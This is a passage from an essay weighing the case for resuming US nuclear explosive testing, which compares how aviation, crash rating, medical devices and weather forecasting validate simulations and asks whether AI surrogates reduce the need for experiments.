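Scheber offered the most concrete technical argument at the symposium. He said a warhead type still in the stockpile had failed a nuclear test before 1992 and that nobody had explained why. The laboratories changed the design and the servicing procedures, but the moratorium prevented them from testing the fix. In another warhead, they had doubts about a moving part that gave the military a choice of settings. They disabled the part instead of repairing it and testing the repair.

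If Scheber is right about the failed test, it is a better reason to explode a weapon than anything in the general argument about finished products. But his information is old, and he acknowledged that he had not seen details of warhead reliability for some years. Miller says the laboratories have explained many of the old anomalies since testing ended, but he does not say whether this is one of them. The second case shows that a weapon can pass every assessment because its owners no longer require it to do something difficult. Reliability figures would not reflect this drawback of the moratorium.

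Scheber also doubts that the archive of more than 1,000 tests is as useful as people assume. Testing ended so abruptly that the laboratories had no chance to run tests designed to check the simulations they were about to write. One modern, well-instrumented test could therefore be more useful for checking simulations than a typical test in the archive.

In *U.S. Nuclear Weapon Testing?*, Payne (2026) argues that most people are asking the wrong question about future weapons. He wants officials to decide what they will need to deter Russia, China and North Korea, and then ask whether developing it requires a test. His own answer for now is "it depends." Payne, who co-founded the institute where Schneider works, accepts that the annual assessment is careful and honest, but it covers only the weapons the country already has.

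Payne disagrees with Miller less than he appears to. Miller says that stewardship works for designs well grounded in past tests, which implies that a radically new weapon might need a test explosion. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, served in 1999 on the last outside panel to review the stockpile. A year later, he more bluntly called it "nonsense" to put redesigned weapons into service untested. Whether the United States needs radically new weapons is a question of military strategy, on which physicists have no special authority.

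### Political reasons

A government might also test to send a political message, even if all its warheads were in perfect condition. Goodman and Mallin note that the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, a set of policy proposals for the next Republican president, recommended a return to testing. In his October 2025 announcement, President Trump gave other countries' testing as the reason, and in February 2026 the State Department's Thomas DiNanno explained that the phrase "on an equal basis" referred to alleged Russian and Chinese tests. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, argues that those tests more than justify the decision.

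Franklin Miller asked the symposium to separate the technical reasons for testing from the political ones, and he rejected both. The people who examine the weapons say they don't need a test, and he sees no reason to copy an adversary for its own sake. He pointed out that the Soviet Union built a giant low-flying craft called the Ekranoplan, an expensive failure that the United States sensibly ignored.

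Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, thinks that the lifetimes of old pits are uncertain and that the United States missed a chance to study aging before it stopped testing. Peters quotes him at length for these views, but Hecker opposes new tests. He wrote in November 2025 that the United States could learn important things from them but "would lose more than it stands to gain."

Arms control groups and many former officials make the same argument about losses. Ernest Moniz, the former energy secretary, called testing unnecessary, unwise and unwelcome to the people who live near the site. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would then test too and catch up on nuclear knowledge. China would gain the most because it has conducted so few tests.

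Payne and Scheber call this a myth, because historical studies have found that countries build weapons mainly for their own reasons. They may be right about arms races in general, but a Kremlin spokesman said on the day of Trump's announcement that Russia would "respond in kind" if the United States tested, according to CISAC. He could have been bluffing. Even so, other countries' own reasons might well include wanting test data, and an American test would make it much easier politically to get it.

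### How long a test would take

The time needed to prepare a nuclear test depends on its purpose. Current policy requires the NNSA to be able to conduct an underground test with limited instruments within 36 months of an order, though the agency has warned that laws and regulations could delay it. The Energy Department told Congress in 2011 that a small test for political reasons might take only six to ten months.

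If preparations had begun on the day of Trump's announcement, a purely political test could have taken place between April and August 2026. A test with limited instruments might have had to wait until October 2028, three months before the end of his term. An experiment designed to settle a scientific question would probably take even longer. The quickest test would therefore produce the least information and provide little of what Scheber wants.

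Federal law does little to stop the United States from testing again. It prohibits underground tests unless another country has conducted one since September 1996, and India, Pakistan and North Korea all have. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to require the head of the NNSA to certify publicly, before each test, that simulation could not achieve the same result. But the president appoints that official, which weakens the proposal.

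Preparations don't seem to have started. Soon after the announcement, CNN reported that the Energy Department had no plans for explosive tests and that nobody had told its staff what the president meant. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) said in December that it was still unclear what change of policy, if any, would follow. Arms Control Today reported that the United States had cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the moratorium and the test ban treaty, which it had never done before.

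The officials responsible for the weapons have not asked for a test. Brandon Williams told senators in April 2025, before he took over the NNSA, that he would not recommend one, but that the decision was not his to make. In May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was "not a need for explosive testing" (Salem, 2026, *Wright*), though he and Williams acknowledged that the president could still choose to test. By October 2026 the administration was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). As of early December, the United States had not announced a nuclear explosive test.

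### Designers who have never tested a weapon

Miller told Congress in 1992 that the country was not ready to limit testing. He named two conditions: the laboratories would have to find ways to keep the weapons reliable, and ways to stop their expertise and judgement from eroding. In his 2025 paper, he quoted his earlier words and declared the first condition met. He did not say the same of the second, and elsewhere in the paper he admitted that the skills needed for major changes to a warhead have "atrophied."

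Schneider says the country now has its least experienced weapons designers since the late 1940s. This is hard to dispute if experience is measured by involvement in nuclear tests, since a designer who was 30 at the last test turned 64 in 2026.

Some of the knowledge such people take with them is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't fully write it down, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed weapons designers about it for a 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. The designers described their computer programs as simplifications and said it took judgement and long experience to know when to believe the results.

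MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that had tried to copy the first American bombs. Soviet scientists had detailed information from a spy at Los Alamos but did not test a bomb until August 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952. Both countries also had to build factories for the nuclear material, so the delays are weak evidence on their own, but they suggest that documents alone don't let a new team start where the old one stopped. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work and testing stopped for long enough, people might have to partly reinvent nuclear weapons. They thought this could help disarmament, while Schneider sees it as the danger.

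Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore's scientists in the late 1980s, describes the tests as rites of passage in his 1996 book *Nuclear Rites*. A young scientist who had taken a design through a successful explosion gained standing among colleagues and a sense of mastery over the weapons.

In Gusterson's account, the old designers' confidence came partly from real feedback and partly from belonging to a group that rewarded success with authority. A designer could earn that authority from a handful of explosions, which prove rather little. When the laboratories stopped testing, they lost a source of knowledge, but also a source of confidence that might have exceeded that knowledge.

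Both studies describe people trained in the testing era, so they can't show how well newer experiments have replaced that training. Miller thinks the laser has helped, because young scientists learn to question their assumptions by using it. They have certainly had predictions proved wrong that way, but it hasn't given them practice at judging a complete weapon, which they have to do every year.

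### Would a few tests cure overconfidence?

Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories, yet he thinks the few "demonstration" tests Schneider suggests would do little to reduce it. The tests would probably work as planned, which might make the designers even more confident. He believes only a long programme of difficult tests, in which people were allowed to fail, would keep designers humble, and he doesn't think the country needs one.

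The arithmetic mostly supports him. Suppose a lift company believes that 98% of its new designs will work the first time. It may be right, or the true rate may be 85%.

| Number of new lifts tried | Chance that all work if the true rate is 98% | Chance that all work if the true rate is 85% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 94% | 61% |
| 30 | 55% | 0.8% |

Somebody who started out giving the company a 50% chance of being right would raise that to only about 60% after seeing three lifts work. The company's own engineers would probably take the same three successes as proof. Thirty successes in a row would raise the first person's estimate to almost 99%.

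But Miller's prediction that the tests would succeed assumes that the designers' confidence is justified, which is the point in dispute. If the lift company is overconfident, three trials have a 39% chance of producing at least one failure, which would be very informative. So a few tests could expose overconfidence, even though successful ones would provide little reassurance. They would be much less likely to expose it if officials chose the best-understood weapon to avoid embarrassment, as a government making a political point would be tempted to do.

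Experiments other than nuclear tests can also show experts that they are overconfident, and they do less political damage. But experts can nearly always find a good reason why a failure in another field doesn't apply to their own. The failure of the first fusion campaign should have made people more humble, for example, but the NNSA had a sound reason for thinking that it didn't apply to the stockpile.

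### The objection that stewardship works too well

Schneider wants to test because he thinks stewardship is too weak, while Prager and Córdova Carrizales, two physicists who oppose testing, think it is too strong. They argue that the test ban was meant to slow nuclear weapons development by limiting what countries could learn, and that stewardship avoids this limit because American scientists now learn more about nuclear explosions than they did by testing. The stewardship programme employs about 8,100 scientists and 13,200 engineers.

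They fear that other countries will respond with programmes of their own or with new weapons. They cite as an example a laser facility under construction in China, with an experimental bay about 50% larger than Livermore's. They also fear that stewardship will produce new designs and that somebody will then want to test them. They consider testing with little or no stewardship the worst of three possible futures, and the present arrangement better. They would prefer neither testing nor stewardship, or at least a much smaller programme that kept the weapons safe and secure but accepted slightly less certainty that they would work.

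They can accept that because they think a technical measure of reliability makes no sense for a deterrent. It seems inconceivable to them that an enemy would attack in the hope that thousands of American weapons were duds. This argument is persuasive for scattered failures, but less so for a fault shared by every weapon of one type. Schneider worries that the United States is keeping so few types that one faulty type would matter a great deal. Even then, an enemy would have to know about the fault and be willing to risk its survival on it.

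Their claim about an arms race is harder to assess. China may be building its laser because of Livermore's, or for fusion energy, or because its own weapons scientists want one. Payne's argument that countries follow their own plans weakens Prager and Córdova Carrizales's case as much as that of the opponents of testing. Closing the stewardship programme could also make the technical case for testing much stronger, if the laboratories could no longer vouch for the weapons. Clinton made stewardship a condition of supporting the treaty. Their most convincing point is about new designs. The further a design moves from the tested weapons, the more stewardship looks like weapons development to other governments, and the weaker the evidence that the design will work.

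### What outsiders cannot judge

In these disputes, outsiders can check the statistics of small numbers of tests and compare the published costs, but secrecy keeps them from finding out whether the laboratories ever explained Scheber's failed test, how large the margins are on the weapons that worry designers most, or how often young designers predict their experiments correctly.

Secrecy puts critics at a disadvantage. Miller writes that any decision to resume testing should take account of all the classified successes of stewardship, which his readers cannot examine. Schneider relies heavily on public documents about old weapons, so Miller can reply that the documents are out of date. Former officials such as Scheber know some old secrets, but most people with current knowledge work for the programme. Secrecy is also a problem for supporters of the programme such as Prager and Córdova Carrizales,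 whose evidence that stewardship works so well comes largely from the laboratories.

A review by people who can see the secret data could settle some of this disagreement. Miller supports one and says it should cover the production plants, the warheads and overconfidence, and whether testing is relevant to any of them. The review would be most convincing if its members included someone who favours testing and someone who has not made a career in weapons, and if they published how many of the old failures remain unexplained.

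## When can simulation stand in for a physical test?

Most of the evidence about nuclear weapons is secret. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices, and the organisations that rate cars for safety, also have to decide how much physical testing a simulation can replace, but they publish their rules and some of their results.

The nuclear record suggests seven conditions for relying on a simulation. Most are part of the weapons laboratories' method, as Miller describes it.

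| Condition | Evidence from the nuclear record |
| --- | --- |
| Equations that include everything important | Something was missing from the simulations for decades, and designers covered the gap with adjustable numbers |
| An archive of whole-system tests | Scientists still find errors in their programs by comparing them with records of old explosions |
| Parts that people can test separately | Samples of aged plutonium showed no sudden swelling |
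| Closeness to tested cases | The first B77 design relied on new concepts and performed badly in its test |
| Margins larger than the uncertainties | A laboratory planned to change one component because its margin was too small |
| Independent reviewers | Outside scientists noticed that the laboratories defined uncertainty differently |
| A way to discover errors | Fusion scientists learned what their simulations had left out by firing the laser |

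### Aircraft: distance from a tested design

In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a test in New Mexico, killing all four people aboard. Gulfstream wanted to show that the jet could take off safely from a short runway on one engine. Just after it left the ground, part of a wing lost lift and the wingtip hit the runway. US accident investigators concluded that Gulfstream had not checked its planned take-off speeds with a simulation, which could have shown that the target speed was unsafe.

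Keith Button tells this story in an *Aerospace America* article, written about eleven years later, on "certification by analysis." This means using simulations instead of some of the flight and ground tests a new aircraft must pass. At the time, American and European regulators accepted it only in limited cases, such as adding an antenna they had already approved on a related model. Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for airliners, thought simulation might eventually replace half of the flight tests. It could also cover combinations of failures too dangerous for a pilot to try.

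The European regulator decides case by case whether simulation can replace a physical test. It considers its experience with the manufacturer and the software, and what has changed since the last certified version, including the materials, the control systems and the range of speeds and altitudes. Willem Doeland, one of its specialists, said that the further a design moves from what is familiar, "the more the need for additional testing is apparent." He admitted that deciding when a test is needed takes engineering judgement. The nuclear reviewers of 2009 had the same difficulty in defining "close enough."

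The accuracy of a flight simulation depends on the manoeuvre as well as the aircraft. In level flight, a common simulation method and a much slower, more detailed one give the same results. Close to a stall, their estimates of a wing's maximum lift differ by 10% to 15%, according to Juan Alonso, an aerospace professor at Stanford. Because lift grows with the square of speed, a difference of that size changes the predicted minimum flying speed by roughly 5% to 8%, or 12 to 19 kilometres per hour for a jet that needs at least 240 to fly.

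This is consistent with the investigators' view that a simulation could have prevented the G650 crash, because a simulation can be good enough to show that one plan is dangerous without being good enough to prove that another is safe. A warning can be less accurate because it only has to make people investigate further, whereas certification allows the aircraft to carry passengers.

Alonso would like a simulation to show that an aircraft meets a safety requirement at least 99.9999% of the time. By the same calculation as in the airbag example, showing this through tests alone would take about 3 million trials without a failure. No manufacturer can run that many, so flight tests don't provide such certainty either. Alonso's practical standard is that simulations should be as good as the flight tests they replace. To meet it, engineers would need to know how large the simulation's errors are,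 and he thought the methods for calculating them were not ready.

### Car crashes: predictions made in advance

Euro NCAP rates the safety of new cars sold in Europe, and its frontal crash ratings have included simulations since January 2026. Its *Crash Protection* (2026) bases 10 of the 40 points for frontal impacts on a combination of simulations and sled tests, in which a machine jolts part of a car as a crash would. The other 30 points come from physical crashes of complete cars.

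Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025), a car manufacturer simulates five crashes for each front seat, at different speeds and with dummies of different sizes. The manufacturer must submit the results at least two weeks before a laboratory repeats two of the five on a sled, and it can't alter its model of the car in the meantime. If the predictions for those two crashes are accurate enough, Euro NCAP accepts the simulations of the other three.

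Euro NCAP allows a generous tolerance. It expresses each injury measurement as a percentage of a limit, and the prediction must be within 30 percentage points of the sled test result. If the dummy's chest measurement is 60% of the limit in the sled test, a prediction of 31% passes. The comparison isn't required when the sled test gives less than 50%. The simulation must also reproduce how certain forces and movements change during the crash.

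A manufacturer whose predictions fail may get a second chance, but it can correct only the starting conditions, such as the belt's position or how hard the sled jolted the car. It can't adjust the simulated airbag to make the predictions match the result, so the sled test still checks the model.

*Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, by Klug, Ressi and colleagues, describes trials of the method on two cars in Europe and three in China. The predictions were reasonably good for the head, chest and pelvis but poor for the lower legs. The simulations greatly overestimated a measure of lower-leg injury in one European car and greatly underestimated it in the other, so no single correction would have fixed both. The dummies, the models and variation between tests may have contributed to the errors, but the team couldn't separate their effects. Euro NCAP has left lower legs out of the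 virtual assessment for now.

Manufacturers still know beforehand which two frontal crashes the laboratory will repeat, so they could concentrate on getting those right. For some side impacts, Euro NCAP has begun choosing the cases at random, and expects to do the same for frontal impacts by 2029.

Klug and colleagues point out that anyone who doubts a simulated crash can currently ask for a physical one. Euro NCAP also plans to start using detailed models of the human body instead of models of dummies in 2029. That option will then disappear, because nobody can put a living person through the same crash to check the model. Euro NCAP will have to rely more on checking the body model beforehand and making sure nobody changes it between uses, much as the weapons laboratories rely on checks that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

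Sandia's new truck for transporting nuclear weapons is a mixed case. In August 2026, Sandia Lab News reported in *Sandia conducts next-level test for secure transportation vehicle* that the final full-scale crash test took place in autumn 2025. Engineers recorded nearly 500 channels of data on forces, temperatures and movements, about five times as many as in a test they would already consider complex. They will compare the results with their predictions, then use the data for the simulation tool described earlier.

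Sandia Lab News doesn't report how accurate the predictions were. The only earlier full-scale crash test, in 2020, was a side impact, while this one was head-on. If the engineers adjust the tool to fit both, they will have no full-scale crash left to check it against. Its predictions should still be fairly reliable for a head-on crash at a slightly different speed. Predicting what happens when a truck rolls down a bank would be a much bigger extrapolation, and the engineers would need other evidence, such as tests of the parts a roll would damage.

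### Medical devices: the cost of being wrong

In the United States, companies can use simulations to support an application to sell a medical device. In 2021, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained that such applications "often lack a clear rationale" for trusting the model (Lenz, 2022). FDA's final guidance on what applicants should provide, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), covers simulations based on physics or other known mechanisms. It excludes purely statistical models, according to a presentation by FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024).

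The FDA's approach extends V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. A company must first state a specific question about the real world, such as whether the device will crack under the heaviest repeated load expected. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The company then explains how the simulation will help answer the question and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

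The amount of evidence a simulation needs depends on how much the decision relies on it and how bad a wrong decision would be, according to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*. A company that makes stents, small mesh tubes that hold arteries open, might use a simulation to pick the size most likely to crack, then test that size in a laboratory. Or it might skip the laboratory and rely on the simulation to show that no size will crack. Even with the same program, the second use needs much stronger evidence because nothing else would catch a mistake.

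V&V 40 lists 23 factors for judging that evidence, according to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*. One is whether the company compared its simulation with one physical sample, several, or enough for proper statistics. Neither the standard nor the FDA sets a general threshold for how much evidence is enough, so someone still has to judge each case. Pathmanathan says companies should explain before the study why the planned evidence would be sufficient. If the results then miss the company's own targets, it can still argue that they are adequate.

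By this reasoning, simulations of nuclear weapons need about the strongest evidence of any. Decisions about the weapons rely heavily on them, because nobody can run a new whole-system test, and a mistake could be disastrous. A standard of accuracy that works for crash ratings, where testers still crash complete cars into barriers, would be far too low for nuclear weapons, though this doesn't mean the laboratories' evidence is too weak.

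### Weather: being wrong every day

People have made much progress in weather forecasting without most of the other conditions. Nobody can take the atmosphere apart or test it on a bench, and small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly.

Good equations weren't enough to make a simulation accurate. In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published the first attempt to calculate the weather from the laws of physics, which he had done by hand. He predicted that the air pressure at one place would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, more than the difference between a severe storm and a fine day, but it hardly changed. His equations were mostly sound, but small imbalances in his starting data had caused this enormous error.

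Weather forecasters learn of their errors within days. Suppose a forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on only 60 of them. If 70% had been right each time, there would be only about a 2% chance of so few wet days. The forecaster can discover this within a year or two and correct the method, but the fusion laser at Livermore would need about ten years to produce 100 results.

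This steady correction has helped forecasters extend useful forecasts by roughly a day per decade since about 1980. It works less well for rare events. If a city has one terrible flood in a century, there is almost no record of how well anyone can predict such floods there. A simulation of the climate in fifty years uses much of the same physics as a weather forecast, but its users have to decide whether to trust it long before they can check it against the actual climate.

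### Which conditions are necessary?

The only condition that all of these fields require is a way to discover errors. In practice, this means a measurement that could contradict the simulation and that nobody used to build it. The weapons laboratories meet this condition for parts of a weapon, because new experiments can show that their simulations are wrong. For the whole weapon, they have only the old tests, which become a weaker check each time people use them to improve the simulations.

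A simulation also seems to need test data from conditions close to those it predicts, and carrying on despite a known gap can lead to disaster. When the space shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of foam hit its wing. Boeing engineers told NASA during the flight that the panels along the wing's front edge were not a concern, though they admitted that the conditions were "significantly outside the test database," according to NBC's Today. NASA had twice fired small pellets at such panels to imitate tiny meteorites, but investigators found no record that it had ever tested them with foam. The foam had broken the wing open, and all seven crew members died when the shuttle was destroyed on the way home.

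Extrapolation requires sound equations, although people can sometimes predict a case between two tested ones without them, as with the 4-metre ladder. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940. In *Validating the Need to Validate Code*, Sheahen (2005) says the designers had pushed earlier designs too far and forgotten resonance, in which movement builds up because a force keeps time with it. Most engineers now blame a related effect, in which the wind amplifies the bridge's own twisting. Under either explanation, the designers had calculated for a heavy, steady load and left out an effect that mattered only for a bridge so light and narrow.

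Margins must be larger than the uncertainties when a decision needs a yes-or-no answer and a wrong "yes" would be dangerous. A weather forecaster doesn't need such margins, because he can announce a 50% chance of rain and let people decide whether to carry an umbrella. Large margins can also partly replace whole-system tests. Even Schneider concedes that engineers design bridges very conservatively instead of testing finished ones until they break. But a margin protects only against the kind of failure it was meant for, and extra strength against heavy lorries would not necessarily have saved the Tacoma bridge from the wind.

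An archive of whole-system tests is close to necessary when the parts interact strongly, as the small flaws in the fusion targets did. When the parts interact only weakly, engineers often need only tests of the parts and a generous margin. The archive also has to contain good measurements. Russia and China have recorded advanced measurements from far fewer tests than the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and this limits how well they can simulate their weapons.

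Tests of separate parts help a great deal but aren't essential, since weather forecasters improved with hardly any. These tests are mainly useful for finding out why a prediction was wrong. CompositesWorld's *The path toward certification by simulation, Part 1* recommends many small experiments when engineers aren't sure that a model contains the right physics.

Independent reviewers help too, and they matter most where real outcomes are rare. Euro NCAP doesn't need to inspect a manufacturer's model, because it can check the model's predictions against a sled test. Europe's aircraft regulator lacks the expertise to judge every program, so it relies partly on how widely the software is used. It trusts common software more than a company's in-house programs, because other users would probably have found the bugs. Weapons simulation software has very few users to find its bugs, so the laboratories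 need rival teams and outside experts more than an aircraft maker does.

### Can anyone prove that a simulation is right?

Some philosophers and scientists object to the word "validation" altogether. The best-known statement of this view is *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), which is partly about models of groundwater at a proposed nuclear waste site.

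"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (1994) argues that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where everything that could affect the answer is known and included. A mathematical proof is closed in this sense, but a simulation of a real place never is, because its users have incomplete measurements and must fill the gaps with assumptions. If the simulation's results don't match observations, it is often unclear which assumption is wrong.

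Agreement between a model and measurements can be even more misleading. Several different models can produce the same result, as happened with the footbridge, and two mistakes can cancel each other out. A match therefore doesn't prove that the model is true, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, since somebody may have washed a car there.

Oreskes and colleagues also doubt the common precaution of tuning a simulation to half of the data and checking it against the other half. They say the check nearly always fails at first, so modellers adjust the simulation again, and the second half of the data becomes part of the tuning. They cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what had happened years later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, in some cases because the modellers had misunderstood the system and in others because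 conditions had changed unexpectedly.

Defenders of simulation usually argue that a model only has to be accurate enough for a stated purpose, not true. Euro NCAP's definition of validation likewise refers to a model's "intended use." *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) cites some authors who considered validation essential and others who considered it impossible. They disagree partly over the word "validation," which one side uses to mean proof and the other uses to mean meeting a required standard.

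The logical argument also applies to physical tests. If a car protects its dummy in one crash test, that doesn't prove the next car off the production line will do the same. Oreskes and colleagues accept that no general claim about the natural world can be certain, so logic alone gives no reason to prefer a test to a simulation. The weather is about as open as a system can be, yet people sensibly plan harvests around forecasts from weather models.

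Their better objection, in the notes to their article, is to ask who decides what is adequate if a model only needs to be "adequate." Modellers who can't meet a standard may be tempted to lower it. Something like this happened with the virtual crash tests. Klug and colleagues write that the thresholds had to be high enough for people to trust the results, but also achievable for the industry with reasonable effort. When the predictions for lower legs were poor, Euro NCAP stopped using them.

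That was more honest than awarding points for predictions known to be poor, and physical crashes still test the legs. But it would be a worrying precedent in a field with no physical tests to fall back on. Limited validation is enough only if someone other than the modeller sets the limit, preferably before seeing the results, and people remember what it was. For example, a weapons simulation that is good enough to assess an old part isn't necessarily good enough to certify a new warhead.

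In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) also think the major bottleneck is checking a program's equations against reality. They think scientists can check with high confidence that the program solves those equations. Faster computers help much more with checking the solution than with checking the equations, which needs measurements.

### Maintaining a known object and discovering a new one

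The owner of a working object usually needs to know only whether a part has changed enough to matter. When an engineer uses a simulation to compare a tested object with a slightly altered copy, many of the simulation's errors cancel. Similarly, bathroom scales that read 3 kilograms too high still correctly show that somebody has gained 1 kilogram. A new object has no tested version to compare it with, so the simulation's full error counts.

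The errors don't always cancel. The braking program described earlier gave the wrong result for the wet road because its mistake was about the brakes, and the brakes had changed. So a maintenance engineer has to know whether a change affects something the simulation handles badly.

Medical device engineers already treat the two jobs separately. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* concerns the metal plates surgeons use to hold broken ribs together. One use of the simulation is to check whether a small change, such as a different number of holes, makes a plate worse than the existing one in a standard bending test. Another is to predict how well plates of a new shape will perform. The study has a separate question for each use, so a good answer to one doesn't settle the other.

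Maintenance has the further advantage that people can inspect the object, while a company still choosing between designs on a screen has nothing to inspect. Miller writes that the weapons laboratories always relied on regular inspection and on factories that could quickly replace a faulty part.

Using a simulation to search for a new design also tends to select designs whose performance the simulation overestimates. Imagine that a company invents 1,000 kinds of climbing rope. Their true strengths average 10 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulation's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The company simulates all 1,000 and picks the one with the highest predicted strength. If both spreads follow a bell curve, that rope's predicted strength will typically be about 14.6 kilonewtons, but its true strength will be only about 12.3. It ranked first partly because it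 is strong and partly because the simulation overestimated its strength. If the company had simulated a single rope chosen for some other reason, the simulation would have been as likely to underestimate its strength as to overestimate it.

The search was still worth doing, because 12.3 is much better than average. But climbers who trusted the figure of 14.6 would be in danger, and the overstatement grows as the company tries more designs. A better simulation would reduce the overstatement but not eliminate it. The company could instead make the ten most promising ropes and pull them until they break. That would avoid 99% of the physical tests and still measure how strong its best rope is.

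## Does AI reduce the need for experiments?

The rope company avoided 99% of its physical tests by using a simulation to choose which ten ropes to pull. AI could help the company in four ways. A surrogate model, which is a fast imitation of a slow simulation, could screen a million ropes instead of 1,000. A program could use the results so far to choose which rope to make and pull next. An AI system could write the simulation's code and check it for mistakes. It could also propose a new theory of what makes fibres strong, which would improve the simulation's equations.

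| Use of AI | Computing | Human labour | Physical trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surrogate model | Saves a great deal after training | Saves waiting time | Saves none by itself |
| Choosing the next experiment | Adds a little | Saves some planning | Saves some |
| Writing and checking code | Saves some if the new code runs faster | Saves a great deal | Saves none directly |
| New theory | Saves some if the equations are simpler | Depends on the theory | Could save many, once trials have confirmed it |

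A faster search can make physical tests more important. Suppose a surrogate imitates the rope company's simulation perfectly and lets the company screen a million ropes instead of 1,000. The predicted strength of the top-ranked rope typically rises from about 14.6 kilonewtons to 16.9, but its true strength rises only from about 12.3 to 13.4. The company gets a better rope, but the simulation now overstates its strength by about 3.5 kilonewtons instead of 2.3.

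Coding assistants mainly save labour. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested weather models on tropical cyclones. They used an assistant to revise their plotting code and tidy their programs for release, but they designed the study themselves, and some forecasts still took more than 6,000 hours of processor time. An AI system can also look for bugs, but a program without bugs can still use the wrong equations.

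A new theory could save the most experiments, because it lets people extrapolate. Once an engineer had added the driver's reaction time to the braking program, two road tests were enough to predict a third. Neural networks usually lack this advantage. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), they interpolate very well but have trouble far from their training data, because they make almost no assumptions about the process that produced it. A theory does make such assumptions, but they may be wrong, so engineers still have to run the third test to check the prediction.

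### Why surrogates copy mistakes

Suppose an engineer runs the earlier footbridge program, which leaves out the soft ground, on 10,000 imaginary bridges and trains a surrogate on the results. The engineer then tests the surrogate on 1,000 more simulated bridges and finds an average error of 0.1 millimetres. That error measures only how closely the surrogate matches the program. The real bridge sinks 12 millimetres, but the surrogate, like the program, predicts about 10. Training it on another million simulated bridges would only bring its prediction closer to the program's 10.

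Measurements can correct the surrogate, but the engineer has to work out which kind of correction to make. Adding 2 millimetres to every prediction makes the surrogate match the real bridge, and so does multiplying every prediction by 1.2. The table shows the results of both corrections for longer bridges with the same beam, load and supports.

| Length (metres) | Surrogate (millimetres) | Surrogate plus 2 | Surrogate times 1.2 | Real bridge |
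| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 33.8 | 35.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 |
| 40 | 80 | 82 | 96 | 82 |

One load test on a 30-metre bridge would show that adding is right and multiplying is wrong. So the engineer may need very few measurements, as long as they differ enough to distinguish between the explanations. Livermore's fusion scientists corrected their surrogate with only four laser shots.

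### Weather forecasts

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines real observations with a physics-based simulation, so they are not pure surrogates. Because the observations keep correcting the simulation, a model trained on ERA5 can forecast better than the simulation can on its own.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both AI and physics-based models. It began using its AI model, the AIFS, for daily forecasts on 25 February 2025 and said that making a forecast took about 1,000 times less energy (ECMWF, 2025). According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI model's errors are 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. The centre still needs the physics-based model for fine detail, because that model has a resolution of 9 kilometres,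 while the AI model's is 31 kilometres.

The AI model reduces the computing needed for a forecast, but not the measurements. Forecasters use tens of millions of observations a day (Dance, 2025), and both AI and physics-based models need an estimate of the present weather to start from. A physics-based system still produces that estimate. ECMWF (2026) is also experimenting with AI models that learn directly from observations. If these succeed, forecasters might be able to drop the simulation, but they would depend even more on observations.

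An upgrade that ECMWF prepared for May 2026 showed how closely its AI model was tied to the simulation. It made the estimate of the present weather more accurate, but the AI model's forecasts got worse. The model's errors in air temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%, according to *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues. Someone who has learned to subtract 3 kilograms from the reading on faulty scales will make a similar mistake when the scales are repaired. The team fixed most of the problem by training the model further on data that included about five and a half months of the new estimates. A small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic, probably because those months included little winter sea ice.

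The hardest test for such models is weather more extreme than anything in their training data. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) collected 162,751 cases from 2020 in which the temperature somewhere on land broke the local record for that month set between 1979 and 2017, the years the AI models had been trained on. Leading AI models did well on ordinary days but worse than ECMWF's physics-based model on record-breaking ones. The further the temperature went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

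Part of the problem was the kind of forecast Zhang and colleagues tested. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will reach 32°C if a sea breeze arrives and 42°C if it doesn't, with equal chances, and the local record is 40°C. A model trained to minimise its squared error predicts the average, 37°C. It will never forecast a record on such a day, even if it has the odds right. A single run of a physics-based model gives either 32°C or 42°C, so it will forecast some records, including some that don't happen. Zhang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by also looking at cases where the forecast, rather than the weather, broke the record. The physics-based model again did better, but the AI models were still predicting averages.

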